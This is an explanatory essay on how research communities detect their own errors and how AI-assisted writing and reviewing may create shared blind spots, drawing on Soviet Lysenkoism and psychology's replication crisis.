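# When AI-assisted research communities could lose the ability to detect their own mistakes

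## How research communities find errors, and what AI changes

A research community is a group of people who work on related questions and who read, use and judge one another's results. Its members make mistakes all the time, such as mislabeling a column in a dataset, leaving a bug in the analysis code, or drawing a conclusion that does not follow. The field stays reliable because somebody, often from outside the team that made the mistake, finds most of the serious ones. Error detection here means finding that a result or argument is wrong. Correction comes afterward, when other people accept the finding and act on it. In the past few years, scientists have started using large language models (AI systems trained on huge amounts of text, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) to produce research and, increasingly, to judge it. People now disagree about whether fields that work this way will keep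 noticing when they are wrong.

### The layers of checking

Researchers can detect an error decades before their field corrects it. Jason Hu, who works on research integrity at the publisher Taylor & Francis, gives a nineteenth-century example in his essay *When Errors Become Consensus* (2026). The chemist Justus von Liebig taught that protein powered the muscles, and in 1865 he launched a meat extract based on that theory. In the same year two outsiders, Adolf Fick and Johannes Wislicenus, climbed a Swiss mountain on a diet without protein, measured the nitrogen they excreted, and concluded that fat and carbohydrate had fueled the climb. Later studies found hardly any protein in the extract. Liebig defended his theory aggressively, the extract kept selling, and the theory shaped research and diets for decades.

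An error in a modern paper can meet five layers of checking. The first is the author, who has access to everything, including the raw data and abandoned analyses. But an author who made a wrong assumption while doing the work will probably still hold it while checking. The second is peer review, in which a journal or conference asks a few specialists whether to publish. Reviewers are competent and somewhat detached from the work, but they often see little beyond the manuscript. In *Why Science Is Not Necessarily Self-Correcting* (2012), the Stanford medical researcher John Ioannidis called most published papers "synoptic advertisements of the actual research", because the data, protocols and code behind them were rarely available.

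Replication means testing a published claim again with new data. It costs much more than reproduction, which means re-running the original analysis on the original data, but it can expose errors that leave no trace in the paper, such as a result that arose by chance. Open criticism, through letters, rival papers and questions at conferences, can come from anyone at any time. Finally, practical use can expose an error when doctors prescribe a drug, engineers build a device or other scientists build on a result, and it doesn't work. Users have a strong reason to notice such failures, but they can't always see them. Liebig's customers, for example, could not easily tell a nourishing broth from one that was merely tasty.

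At every layer, a checker needs access to the work, the competence to judge it, a reason to spend time on it, and the freedom to object. Outsiders can often tell when one of these is missing, for example because a laboratory withholds its data, nobody has attempted a replication, or a critic has lost her job. Checks also need to be independent, meaning that the chance of a check missing an error does not depend on whether the author or another checker missed it. A lack of independence is much harder to see, because people do check the work and report that they found no errors.

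### Shared blind spots

Suppose five people check a body of work, their checks are independent, and each check has a catch rate of 50%, meaning it finds half of the errors present. Each check halves the number of errors left, so 1/32 of the original errors, or 3.1%, remain after all five.

Now suppose that a share *b* of the errors lies in a shared blind spot, a set of errors that all the checkers miss for the same reason. They may use the same software, or have learned the same assumption from the same teachers. Outside the blind spot, each of *k* checkers independently catches a share *d*. The share of errors that everyone misses is then

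*b* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *d*)^*k*

The first term is the share of errors in the blind spot, which no checker catches. The second is the share of errors outside it that every checker misses, and it shrinks with each added checker. To keep the comparison fair, suppose each checker still catches half of all errors. If *b* is 10%, each must catch 5/9 of the remaining 90%, since 0.9 × 5/9 = 0.5. Together, five such checkers miss 0.1 + 0.9 × (4/9)^5, or 11.6% of all errors.

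| Number of checkers | Errors missed, no blind spot | Errors missed, 10% blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 27.8% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 11.6% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 10.0% |

Adding checkers never brings the last column below 10%. The top row shows that testing one checker alone, however carefully, gives no information about the blind spot. With two checkers, the difference is still small enough to go unnoticed. It becomes large only after many people have checked, which is when a community feels safest.

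The kind of checker therefore matters more than the number of checkers. Adding a sixth checker of the same kind to the five above lowers the share of errors that survive from 11.6% to 10.7%. Adding one who catches half of all errors, including half of those in the blind spot, lowers it to 5.8%.

Real blind spots are often only partial. A second checker is less likely to catch errors the first one missed, but extra checkers still help, though more slowly than the figures for independent checkers suggest. Researchers can estimate how much they help by measuring how far their misses overlap, for instance by planting known errors in a paper and recording who misses which. They have begun to do this with AI reviewers, the language models that write criticisms of papers.

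### Does science correct itself?

Ioannidis does not reject the idea that science corrects itself in the very long run, but he objects that nobody knows how long that takes. Many scientists would say that errors are corrected eventually, a view he traces to the sociologist Robert Merton. They reason that because no scientific result is beyond question, a replication will sooner or later expose whatever is wrong and the record will change. But between any two dates, the share of correct results in a field may rise or fall, and a field with low standards can lower the average for science as a whole if it grows fast enough.

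Advances such as computers, aircraft and longer lives show that some scientific results are right, but not what proportion are wrong. People often cite such progress in response to concerns about scientific error, a reply Ioannidis considers very weak. If correct results multiply but wrong ones multiply faster, a field will have more successes each year, but its results will deserve less trust because a smaller share of them will be correct.

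He also sorted claimed discoveries into six groups, by whether the discovery was right or wrong and whether a later replication got it right, got it wrong, or never took place. Self-correction is the group in which a correct replication follows a wrong discovery, and he put at most 1% of psychology's claimed discoveries there. He estimated that about 2% were wrong discoveries that a replication had wrongly confirmed. On those figures, a second study of a false claim was more likely to repeat the error than to expose it. That is to be expected when, as he noted, the original investigators or believers in the same theory do much of the replicating. Some 96% of claims had no replication at all, and he classed 53% as "unchallenged" fallacies.

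That last number comes from a calculation that other psychologists had made. If 100 of 1,000 hypotheses are true and studies detect a real effect 35% of the time, they find 35 of the true ones. At the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, 45 of the 900 false ones pass as well. So 45 of the 80 positive findings, or 56%, are false, and researchers had tried to replicate only a few of the false ones. The result depends heavily on the guess that one hypothesis in ten is true, and Ioannidis gave a range of 30% to 95% for the unchallenged errors. The scarcity of replications is more certain because it comes from a count of published papers. Psychologists have since run large replication projects that tested published findings directly.

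Ioannidis's most troubling point, which does not depend on these numbers, is that researchers in a declining field can believe it is sound. Phrenologists, who read character from the bumps on people's skulls, dominated the study of mind and brain for much of the nineteenth century and must have felt secure. Ioannidis imagined a planet on which whole disciplines study effects that do not exist. Their published discoveries measure only the researchers' biases, and since nobody there respects replication, nobody suspects this.

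### What AI changes

For a long time, even a plausible bad paper took months of work and real expertise to write, which kept many from being written. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, argues that peer review and the other filters of science implicitly relied on this. AI has made plausible papers easy to produce but has not made checking them easier to the same degree. An author works out an argument once, while each reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct it from the prose. A community can keep up only if its members have enough hours to cover the number of papers multiplied by the time it takes to check one. If output doubles and those hours do not, some papers go unchecked or all of them get less attention. Ma cites an early symptom from October 2025, when the computer science section of arXiv, the main public server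 for unreviewed papers in the field, began to require that survey articles pass peer review first because AI had made them so quick to write.

The best current figures on scientists' use of AI come from *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech. The researchers surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain and analyzed about 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini. Nearly half of the scientists used some form of AI every day. Among those who reported a net saving of time, the average was just under seven hours a week (Campus Technology, *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs*, 2026). Most of the saved time went back into research.

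*Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) reports that about 44% of the scientists surveyed said their main constraint had shifted toward later stages such as experiments and data collection, and 41% had a larger backlog of untested hypotheses than before. Of those who saved time using AI, 89% spent more than a tenth of the saving on checking its output, and 46% spent more than a quarter. The survey recruited through online panels, which may over-represent keen users. Its figures also measure time spent checking, not the share of errors caught. They mainly cover the first layer of checking, in which researchers check the output of their own tools, rather than any checking others do afterwards.

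Scientists have reasons to adopt AI tools even if they doubt that the tools help their field. *Scientists feel super negative about AI, new poll finds* (BizPac Review, 2026) reports that in a poll of 1,907 researchers by the journal *Nature*, almost 60% believed they would fall behind without AI, while only 23% thought it was having a positive effect on research and 31% a negative one. *Charting a Course for AI in Science* (Issues in Science and Technology) cites a 2025 survey in which 58% of researchers worldwide used AI tools but only 27% felt adequately trained in them.

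A larger volume of papers means fewer checks on each one. AI may also leave reviewers with the same blind spots as writers, since the same few models may help to write a paper and to judge it. This worry goes back largely to *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (Messeri and Crockett, 2024). Messeri, an anthropologist, and Crockett, a psychologist, read scientists' proposals for AI and found roles for it throughout research, from reading the literature and suggesting hypotheses to standing in for data or human subjects, analyzing results, and reviewing the finished papers. Each role creates demand for the next, because faster analysis yields more papers than people can review. They compared the outcome to a field planted with one crop, which is efficient but vulnerable to a single pest, and warned of a science in which "we produce more but understand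 less". In their view, more capable models would not remove the danger, and more convincing ones might worsen it by inviting more trust. Their argument draws on the psychology of trust and the sociology of science, and they did not measure whether AI-assisted fields miss more errors.

The narrowing of focus reported in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) leaves fewer people working by other methods who might notice a contradiction, though it doesn't by itself mean that researchers share a blind spot. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied how 1,819 academic scientists used ChatGPT and found that they asked it to clarify, check or revise its output after about a third of their requests. Asking ChatGPT to check its own output is a poor example of an independent check, though the scientists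 surely checked some of the other answers elsewhere.

Hu adds that people can mistake repetition for confirmation. In 2008, a journal retracted a trial of omega-3 supplements for lung disease because of falsified data. Eleven years later, more than 100 papers, reviews and textbooks still cited it favorably, almost all without mentioning the retraction. Language models trained on such literature can repeat the claim indefinitely, and each repetition looks like another source supporting it.

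*AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) makes the hopeful case that AI can test ideas as well as multiply them, by comparing rival models against data and reconciling old experiments with new hypotheses on a scale that no individual could match. In the formula, cheap AI reviewers raise *k* and better ones raise *d*. Both help catch errors outside the blind spot, and the size of the gain depends on *b*. If 40% of errors lay in a shared blind spot, two checkers who each caught half of all errors would together miss 41.7%, and ten would still miss 40%.

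Some checks don't depend on the model that produced the work. A formal proof is written so that a computer program can verify every step, regardless of which system wrote it. A predicted protein function has to be tested in a laboratory and then in a living system. Mihai Codreanu, who co-led the Google survey, told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that he expects people to keep validating AI output in the short and medium term even if models get very good, because experimental replication and expert judgment are core to the scientific method. But laboratory tests are slow and expensive, and hypotheses are piling up waiting for them, so a laboratory with more hypotheses than it can test will be tempted to let another model decide which are correct.

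## Soviet genetics under Lysenko: political control of criticism

Trofim Lysenko, a Soviet agronomist, denied that genes exist and, with Stalin's backing, became the most powerful figure in Soviet biology. Most Soviet geneticists knew he was wrong, and many said so until 1948. Biologists could still detect errors for years after correction had stopped, until the state destroyed much of what they needed to do so.

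### Mass use before testing

Farmers sow winter wheat in autumn because it needs a spell of cold before it can flower. In the late 1920s Lysenko proposed chilling the seed and sowing it in spring, to spare the crop the frosts that often killed it. Vernalization, as this treatment is called, does affect plants, and botanists in the United States, Russia and Germany had studied it before him. Lysenko also claimed that it greatly increased yields and that plants passed on the changes it caused to their offspring. Earlier researchers had seen no gain in yield, according to *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019), and geneticists already knew that such changes are not inherited.

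In November 1929, four specialists in plant breeding and physiology said in the national agricultural newspaper that vernalization was promising but should be tested comprehensively before farms adopted it widely. In 1931, the government ordered its immediate use. Forced collectivization had thrown farming into crisis, and officials wanted quick results. Geneticists promised new crop varieties in four to five years, while Lysenko promised them in two to three and soon reported successes that were largely imaginary.

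A fair test would have compared treated and untreated seed sown side by side on comparable plots, in several places and seasons, and used statistics to separate a real gain from ordinary variation between fields. Lysenko rejected statistics and, according to the commentary *"Make America Healthy Again" will make the world sicker* (2025), control groups too. A popular article, Huxley's *Revelations in science*, describes an analysis of yield data from 1935 in which the plant breeder Petr Konstantinov found a gain of at most 4 kilograms per hectare, a twentieth of what Lysenko claimed. Soviet wheat fields typically yielded 700 to 800 kilograms per hectare in the 1940s, so a gain of that size would be about half of 1%, too small for a farmer to tell from his own harvest whether it had occurred.

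By 1935 it was clear that vernalization took an unrealistic amount of labor and could stop seeds from germinating. Lysenko blamed enemies for the failures and made new promises, each of which delayed when anyone could judge him.

### Removing the critics

Talk of enemies appealed to Stalin, who had already begun his terror. In late 1936 the geneticists and Lysenko's supporters held a public debate. Harper (2017) writes in *Human genetics in troubled times and places* that the geneticists clearly won the scientific argument, but that the debate also showed the authorities whom to accuse. The following April, Lysenko complained to the leaders of the Lenin Academy of Agricultural Sciences that they gave his work too little support. Soon afterward the state shot the academy's president and his two deputies. Between 1936 and 1938 it shot 12 of the academy's 52 full members on false charges, and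 in 1938 Lysenko became the academy's president.

Nikolai Vavilov was the academy's first president and the country's leading plant geneticist. In 1939 Lysenko and his chief ideologist, Isai Prezent, complained to the prime minister that Vavilov was making it look as though the country persecuted science. The police arrested Vavilov in 1940, and he died of starvation in prison in 1943. One of Vavilov's former students, who had sided with Lysenko, took over his plant institute and dismissed nearly all of Vavilov's followers.

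Even then, schools and universities continued to teach genetics, and criticism revived after the war, when biologists and plant breeders sent the Communist Party's Central Committee a large number of complaints about Lysenko. In October 1947 he wrote to Stalin, asking for administrative measures against the geneticists. He also reported on his work with branching wheat, which he was growing from 200 grams of seed that Stalin had given him. He promised Stalin 15,000 kilograms per hectare, about twenty times the normal yield, although he knew that earlier attempts to farm this wheat had failed. Stalin replied four days later that the Party would support Lysenko.

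### The August 1948 session

The agricultural academy met in Moscow from July 31 to August 7, 1948. About 700 people attended, including researchers, agronomists, economists and farm machinery operators. The government had just appointed 35 new full members to the academy. Lysenko's speech, which Stalin had reviewed in advance, took up the first day. On the second day, the participants visited Lysenko's experimental station to see the branching wheat.

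Eight of the 56 speakers cautiously defended genetics. They did not dispute Lysenko's supposed achievements, and asked to be allowed to continue their own research alongside his. One pointed out that farmers had already sown millions of hectares with wheat and rye that geneticists had bred. The botanist Petr Zhukovsky promised to accept Lysenko's method if it proved effective in practice. Almost all the other 48 speakers praised Lysenko, and many complained that geneticists had oppressed them.

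Lysenko waited until his closing statement to announce that the Central Committee had examined and approved his report. From then on, criticizing his theory meant opposing the Party. Three of the eight critics recanted immediately and four later. Only the geneticist Iosif Rapoport refused, and the Party expelled him. Anyone counting public objections would now have concluded that Soviet biologists almost all agreed.

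### What the purge destroyed

On August 23, 1948, the minister of higher education ordered the dismissal of everyone who had actively fought Lysenko's doctrine. That autumn alone, 127 teachers lost their posts, including 66 professors. Counting demotions and removals from leadership, the purge affected several thousand people.

It also destroyed textbooks and mutant strains, breeding lines of organisms that carry known mutations. Geneticists cross these strains to learn how traits pass from parents to offspring and where genes lie on the chromosomes. Without its strains, a laboratory can't repeat its old experiments and has one less tool for testing new claims. Replacing them means finding the same mutations again or getting living stock from someone who still has it, and the Soviet Union was cutting itself off from the foreign laboratories that had them.

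With the critics gone, officials approved stranger claims. At scientific meetings in 1950, speakers celebrated Olga Lepeshinskaya, who said she had seen cells emerge from unstructured living matter, and Gevorg Boshyan, who said he had shown viruses turning into bacteria.

### What survived

Some plant breeders kept using genetics and lied about it. Pavel Lukyanenko, a student of Vavilov, had used genetic methods to breed a high-yielding wheat that resisted rust, a fungal disease. He told the 1948 session that his work rested on Lysenko's biology. Such lies preserved useful knowledge, but they also credited Lysenko with the successes of the science he was suppressing, so good harvests became misleading evidence for his theories.

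Physicists were better protected than geneticists. Soviet ideologists had also attacked relativity and quantum mechanics, and *The nuclear shield in the 'thirty-year war' of physicists against ignorant criticism* (1999) connects that conflict with the history of Soviet nuclear weapons. According to Borinskaya and colleagues, only the military importance of nuclear research prevented a session like the one in 1948 from condemning both theories. The government badly wanted nuclear weapons, and a failed bomb would have been harder to disguise than a failed farming method, because a poor harvest can have many causes and could always be blamed on someone else.

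In the 1950s some of this protection extended to genetics. Hydrogen bomb tests had made the biological effects of radiation a military question, and studying inherited damage required geneticists. Archives of the Academy of Sciences, cited in Ichikawa's *Against the Lysenkoites' Hegemony*, show that it decided in 1956 to create a laboratory of radiation genetics within a biophysics institute. An institute of chemical physics later gave Rapoport a department. Lysenko's doctrines had also become mandatory in Eastern Europe, where scientists disguised genetics as radiation biology or microbial research and doctors classed their genetic work as pediatrics or pathology, according to *Recorded interviews with human and medical geneticists*.

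Geneticists abroad kept the science going and could test Lysenko's claims without risking arrest, but they could not correct Soviet biology. Theodosius Dobzhansky, who had left the Soviet Union for the United States, translated one of Lysenko's books in 1946 so that his colleagues could judge it for themselves. In East Germany, which did not adopt the doctrine as its neighbors did, Hans Stubbe repeated the Lysenkoists' experiments under controlled conditions and got the opposite results, Harper reports. Working abroad did not guarantee good judgment, however. Japan had little advanced genetics of its own, scientists there did not fully know what had happened in 1948, and its specialist journals discussed Lysenko's ideas seriously until the mid-1950s.

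Stalin died in 1953, and repression eased. In 1955 three biologists wrote to the Central Committee to demand an end to Lysenko's dominance and collected signatures from scientists in many fields. Ichikawa counts 297 signatures, while Borinskaya and colleagues put the number above 300. The signers included the physicists Lev Landau and Igor Tamm and leaders of the nuclear and space programs, whom the government could hardly dismiss as enemies of Soviet science.

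Lysenko lost the presidency of the agricultural academy in 1956, though the letter may not have been the main reason. In a related paper in Japanese, Ichikawa cites the historian Valery Soyfer, who attributes Lysenko's fall to a fertilizer mixture he had promoted, which performed disastrously when others retested it in 1954. If Soyfer is right, a failed trial eventually counted against Lysenko, but only after the death of the patron who had protected him from the consequences of earlier failures.

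### A slow and partial recovery

Lysenko soon found another patron in the new Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who also faced a farming crisis and liked Lysenko's cheap methods for raising output. By 1957 Khrushchev was openly supporting him. Geneticists had to rebuild their field while the head of government favored its chief opponent. In the autumn of 1956, five leading physicists tried to delay the election of the Academy of Sciences' president, partly because a planned genetics institute still did not exist. They lost the vote, but in 1957 the academy founded an Institute of Cytology and Genetics in Novosibirsk, Siberia.

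A geneticist who arrived at the Siberian institute in 1958 describes its early years in *The Weissmanist–Morganist Strongold in Siberia*. The nuclear physicist Igor Kurchatov had pushed for the institute, and the little-known word "cytology" (the study of cells) came first in its name as camouflage. Many recruits had not worked as geneticists for years. One had been running a state farm and another had become a pianist. The memoirist believed that by the mid-1950s the country had no genetics left to save and that the field had to be revived.

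Genetics returned to the curriculum across the country only after Khrushchev fell from power in October 1964. By then, a generation of biologists had trained without it. One who studied from 1948 to 1953 recalls in *The Man Who Dared* that he and his classmates "had been robbed of a solid education in genetics and biology". Soviet biologists now shared a blind spot, largely absent in the 1930s, for errors that a student of Vavilov's would have caught at once.

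Lysenko's followers also kept many of their jobs. They ran departments and several universities, where they trained more followers. The official who had chaired the 1948 session headed the agricultural academy from 1965 to 1978. A tacit ban on criticizing Lysenko lasted until the mid-1980s. Gordin (2018), in *Lysenko unemployed*, rejects the usual story of a rise and fall and stresses that a country has to dismantle discarded scientific institutions as well as discarded theories. In 2014, a former student of Lysenko's published a book, supported by a program of Russia's culture ministry, that presented Lysenko as a great scientist.

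### How far the comparison with AI holds

Historians disagree about whether terror explains everything that went wrong. If it does, the case has little to teach researchers in freer countries. The historian Nils Roll-Hansen agrees that Stalin's role was central but asks why the leadership did not get better advice from its scientists, in a summary of his research posted by the climate scientist Hans von Storch (*Nils Roll-Hansen: A lesson from Lysenkoism?*, 2010). Part of his answer is that the state built its research institutes so quickly that it could not maintain the usual standards for staffing them. Another part is wishful thinking among scientists as well as politicians. Vavilov himself had promoted Lysenko's career and was still vigorously defending him in the summer of 1935.

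Roll-Hansen also doubts that Stalin was simply choosing ideology over science. Stalin removed the references to "bourgeois science" from Lysenko's speech, which suggests that he thought the theory was true for everyone and that foreign scientists would eventually accept it. Soviet science policy also held that practice was the test of truth, and *Wishful Science* (Roll-Hansen, 2008) examines the role of this principle in the affair. The principle protects a field from empty theorizing only if somebody measures the practical results honestly, and Lysenko was reporting his own.

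Others put more weight on politics. Borinskaya and colleagues think that without Stalin's direction the 1948 session would have been another scandal confined to a single academy. Jon Turney, reviewing Roll-Hansen's book in Times Higher Education (*Why dogma into science won't go*, 2005), suggested that planning science turns into policing scientific thought only under rather special conditions. The historian Lewis Siegelbaum, in *Lysenkoism in Biology*, likewise considers the outcome less typical of the relationship between science and ideology than people often assume.

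The dates help to reconcile these views. The government ordered mass vernalization in 1931, five years before the executions at the academy began, when specialists could still advise caution in a national newspaper. An impatient government, a confident inventor and a scientific establishment willing to give him a chance explain much of that decision, but it took arrests, dismissals and a ban on criticism for the theory to survive three more decades of evidence against it.

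AI-assisted research has no counterpart to the Soviet terror. A scientist who disputes an AI company's claims might lose funding or access to its models, but she can still publish, and the company's competitors would welcome her criticism. Lysenko's mistakes were also obvious to specialists from the beginning, so the Soviet case is weak evidence about errors that nobody has noticed. Those errors are the main worry when the same few models write and check research.

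The 1931 decision is a closer match. Suppose a ministry or a company pays for an AI research system because its developer promises ten years of discoveries in two. The developer then reports a long list of discoveries, and the sponsor, having publicly announced the program, takes the list as proof that the system works. Scientists who depend on the same sponsor have reasons to avoid criticizing the system even without threats; psychologists published many unreliable findings under much milder pressures. The sponsor lacks the kind of test the four specialists asked for in 1929, a comparison with ordinary methods before general use. Someone whose budget does not depend on the result would have to run it.

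## Experimental psychology: publication incentives and flexible analysis

In the 2000s, psychologists argued freely in print, no government dictated their findings, and specialists reviewed their papers before publication. Yet when other researchers later repeated published studies, they got the original result only about half the time in one large project and just over a third of the time in another. Psychologists call this the replication crisis.

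Some experimental psychologists had lost confidence in published findings before there was any public crisis, but readers of the journals did not see their doubts. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) write that by about 2010 they had stopped believing many published findings, and that discussions in their weekly journal clubs often ended in disbelief. They suspected that researchers, without committing fraud, were analyzing the same data in many ways and reporting only what worked. They and many of their colleagues admitted to having done this themselves.

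### Selective publication and small studies

A typical experiment compares two groups, such as people who heard one song and people who heard another. The researcher calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. If this probability is below 5%, psychologists call the result statistically significant. Journals strongly preferred significant results, and researchers often left the others unpublished. Replication Index's *Estimating the False Discovery Risk of Psychology Science* (2022) points out that significance then stops being informative, because all published findings have it, whether true or false. If 20 teams test the same false idea, on average one will get a significant result, and readers will see only that one.

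Many studies were also too small. A study's power is its chance of detecting an effect that exists. *The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioral sciences, covering papers from 1960 to 2011. Average power to detect a small effect was 24%, and it had not risen, although a widely cited article had warned about the problem in 1962.

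Low power makes researchers miss real effects and makes their positive results less trustworthy. In the earlier example, with 100 true hypotheses among 1,000, 45 false ones pass the significance test whatever the power. If power is 80%, 80 true ones also pass, and 36% of the positive results are false. If power is 24%, 24 true ones pass, and 65% of the positive results are false. Small studies also exaggerate the effects they do find, because a modest effect reaches significance in a small sample only when chance makes it look bigger.

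### How four choices raise the error rate

Those calculations assume that only 5% of false hypotheses pass. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, showed how easily ordinary choices push the rate higher. They simulated 15,000 experiments for each set of choices, starting with 20 participants per group and drawing all the numbers from the same distribution, so that no real effect existed. They analyzed each experiment in several ways and recorded whether at least one analysis gave a significant result.

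| What the researcher does | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Runs one planned test | 5% |
| (a) Measures two outcomes and tests each, and their average | 9.5% |
| (b) Adds 10 participants per group if the first test fails | 7.7% |
| (c) Tries the analysis with and without gender | 11.7% |
| (d) Runs three conditions and compares any two, or all three | 12.6% |
| Combines a and b | 14.4% |
| Combines a, b and c | 30.9% |
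| Combines all four | 60.7% |

Each choice is easy to defend. A researcher who measures both how much people like a product and how much they would pay for it may have no strong reason to prefer one measure. But every extra test is another chance for noise to pass as a finding. With *k* unrelated tests of pure noise, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^*k*. The four choices offer 3, 2, 3 and 4 options, which makes 72 possible analyses of a single experiment. Most of these overlap heavily, so the combined false-positive rate of 60.7% is about what 18 unrelated tests would give. A research agent, an AI system that carries out several steps of a project, could run all 72 in minutes.

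In the example of 1,000 hypotheses, the first three choices alone would produce positive results for 278 false ones. Even if they also produced positive results for all 100 true ones, 74% of the positive results would be false.

Simmons and colleagues also ran a real experiment whose conclusion had to be false. They found that students who had listened to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger, according to their birth dates, than students who had listened to an instrumental piece. The difference was statistically significant, but only after an adjustment for the age of each student's father. The short report of the experiment included the adjustment, but described only 20 students and two songs. The full report showed that the researchers had tested 34 students, used a third song, asked many other questions, and checked the results after roughly every ten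 participants.

Everything in the short report was true, and the report met the standards of the time. A reviewer could not have asked about a song that the manuscript left out, and adding more reviewers would not have helped, because they would all have read the same selected account.

The simulation doesn't show how many published findings were false, because that depends on how many researchers made these choices and how often. Replication Index notes that many articles cited it as if it did. In a survey that Simmons and colleagues cite, about 70% of behavioral scientists admitted to one of these choices, looking at their results before deciding whether to collect more data. Many thought this was harmless. In the simulation, a researcher who started with 10 participants per group and tested after each addition, up to 50, found a nonexistent effect 22% of the time.

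### How weak methods spread

Researchers who wanted a result could easily persuade themselves that the analysis that produced it was the right one. Smaldino and McElreath argued that weak methods would spread even without this temptation. They modeled 100 honest laboratories testing new hypotheses, one in ten of which is true. Some laboratories put more effort than others into avoiding false positives, so they make fewer errors but also complete fewer studies. Journals publish a new finding only if it is positive. Periodically, an old laboratory closes and a successful one founds another, much as a productive professor's students start their own groups. The new laboratory inherits its parent's methods with small random changes.

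If a laboratory has power *W* and effort *e*, its false-positive rate is

*W* / (1 + (1 − *W*)*e*)

and its chance of starting a study at each step is 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ *e*. Take two laboratories with 80% power, a careful one with an effort of 75 and a careless one with an effort of 15. The careful one has a false-positive rate of 5% and starts 62.5 studies in 100 steps. The careless one has a rate of 20% and starts 76.5. If both test only new hypotheses, the careful laboratory publishes about 8 papers, of which 36% are false, and the careless one about 20, of which 69% are false. The careless laboratory gains a little from working faster and much more from its errors, which the journals count as discoveries.

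In Smaldino and McElreath's model, laboratories' effort collapsed over many generations. Smaldino and McElreath then made half of all studies replications and set the penalty for a failed replication at 100 times the value of a paper. Effort fell more slowly but still reached its minimum, because some careless laboratories escaped detection by luck and had the best records.

The model shows that rewarding publication could ruin a field's methods without anyone cheating, but not that this happened in psychology. Smaldino and McElreath acknowledge that real hiring committees sometimes read the papers. The model also had an error. In *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023) rebuilt it from the published description, and the programmer did not look at the original code until the new version was working. The results differed in one place because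 the original program had ignored changes in each laboratory's tendency to replicate. In the corrected version, nearly all research became replication for a while before careless new work took over. The main conclusion still held. Kohrt and colleagues doubt that reviewing the code alone would have exposed the mistake.

### Evidence for seeing the future

The crisis became public partly because of a paper that used psychology's normal methods to support a conclusion few psychologists could accept. *Feeling the Future* (Bem, 2011) reported nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants, eight of which gave statistically significant evidence that people can sense future events. In the first, 100 Cornell students guessed which of two curtains on a screen hid a picture. The computer chose the picture's position only after each guess. Students were right 53.1% of the time when the picture was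 erotic and 49.8% of the time when it was not, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

The paper appeared in the prestigious *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. The editor Charles Judd said that some of the journal's most trusted reviewers had examined it, according to Medical Xpress (2010). Psychologists had to conclude either that precognition was real or that studies that looked careful could produce seemingly strong evidence for an effect that did not exist.

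Ritchie, Wiseman and French (2012), in *Failing the Future*, repeated Bem's ninth experiment, which had produced the largest effect. Participants saw a list of words, took a memory test, and then practiced a random half of the words. Bem's participants had recalled more of the words they were about to practice. Ritchie and colleagues used Bem's software, tested 50 participants at each of three universities, and found no such effect. They also noted that Bem's larger experiments had tended to show smaller effects, a pattern that can arise when researchers stop collecting data as soon as a result is significant.

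Ritchie and colleagues found it harder to publish their failed replication of Bem's experiment than to carry it out. *Replication, replication, replication* (2012) describes how the journal that had printed Bem's paper turned theirs down without review because it did not publish replications, successful or not. A couple of further submissions also failed quickly. At the *British Journal of Psychology*, a reviewer suggested that the experimenters' skepticism might have affected the participants, and the editors asked for a fourth study run by believers in psychic powers. Ritchie and colleagues withdrew the paper and published it elsewhere. Nobody had threatened them, and their data were easy to collect, but readers of the original journal would not have learned from it that the experiment had failed to replicate.

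### The large replication projects

A failed test of precognition is weak evidence about the rest of psychology. *Estimating the Reproducibility of Psychological Science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) reported replications of 100 studies from three psychology journals. The replications used large samples and, when available, the original materials. Statistically significant results appeared in 97% of the original studies but only 36% of the replications. The effects in the replications were on average half as large as those in the original studies.

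Psychology found its errors through work that its normal incentives discouraged. Brian Nosek, a psychologist who helped lead the project, called it an example of science correcting itself. According to The Psychologist, he also said that the researchers had volunteered their time for little individual credit.

The most recent evidence comes from SCORE, a program on the credibility of social science funded by the US defense research agency DARPA. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) tested 274 claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. The typical replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect of the original size. 55.1% of the claims replicated, meaning that the new result was statistically significant in the original direction. When each paper counted equally, regardless of how many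 of its claims were tested, the rate was 49.3% overall and 49.0% for the 58 psychology papers. Other definitions of success gave rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The higher rate than in the 2015 project does not show that psychology has improved, because the two projects sampled different journals and many of the SCORE papers predate the reforms.

Other SCORE teams tested whether people or automated methods could predict the outcomes. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that people were right 76% of the time after structured group discussion and 78% in prediction markets, where participants bet on the results, compared with about 50% for guessing. Researchers evidently know a good deal about which findings to doubt, even if they rarely write down those doubts. None of the three automated methods was consistently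 effective, but SCORE began in 2019, and its systems are a poor guide to what current language models could do.

Another team gave the data from 100 papers to at least five independent analysts each. Only 34% of the reanalyses produced nearly the same effect size as the original, and 74% reached the same conclusion. Even competent analysts with no stake in the result make different choices and get different answers. Outsiders could seldom check whether a result depended on such choices, because data were available for only 24% of 600 papers examined.

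### Could changed conditions explain the failures?

Defenders of a finding can always say that a failed replication differed from the original in some way that mattered. For example, Tyner and colleagues ask, if a 2009 study showed participants a picture of President Obama, should a replication today use Obama or the current president? Their teams obtained original materials where possible and had other researchers review each design in advance, but they still warn that a single failed replication doesn't prove the original wrong.

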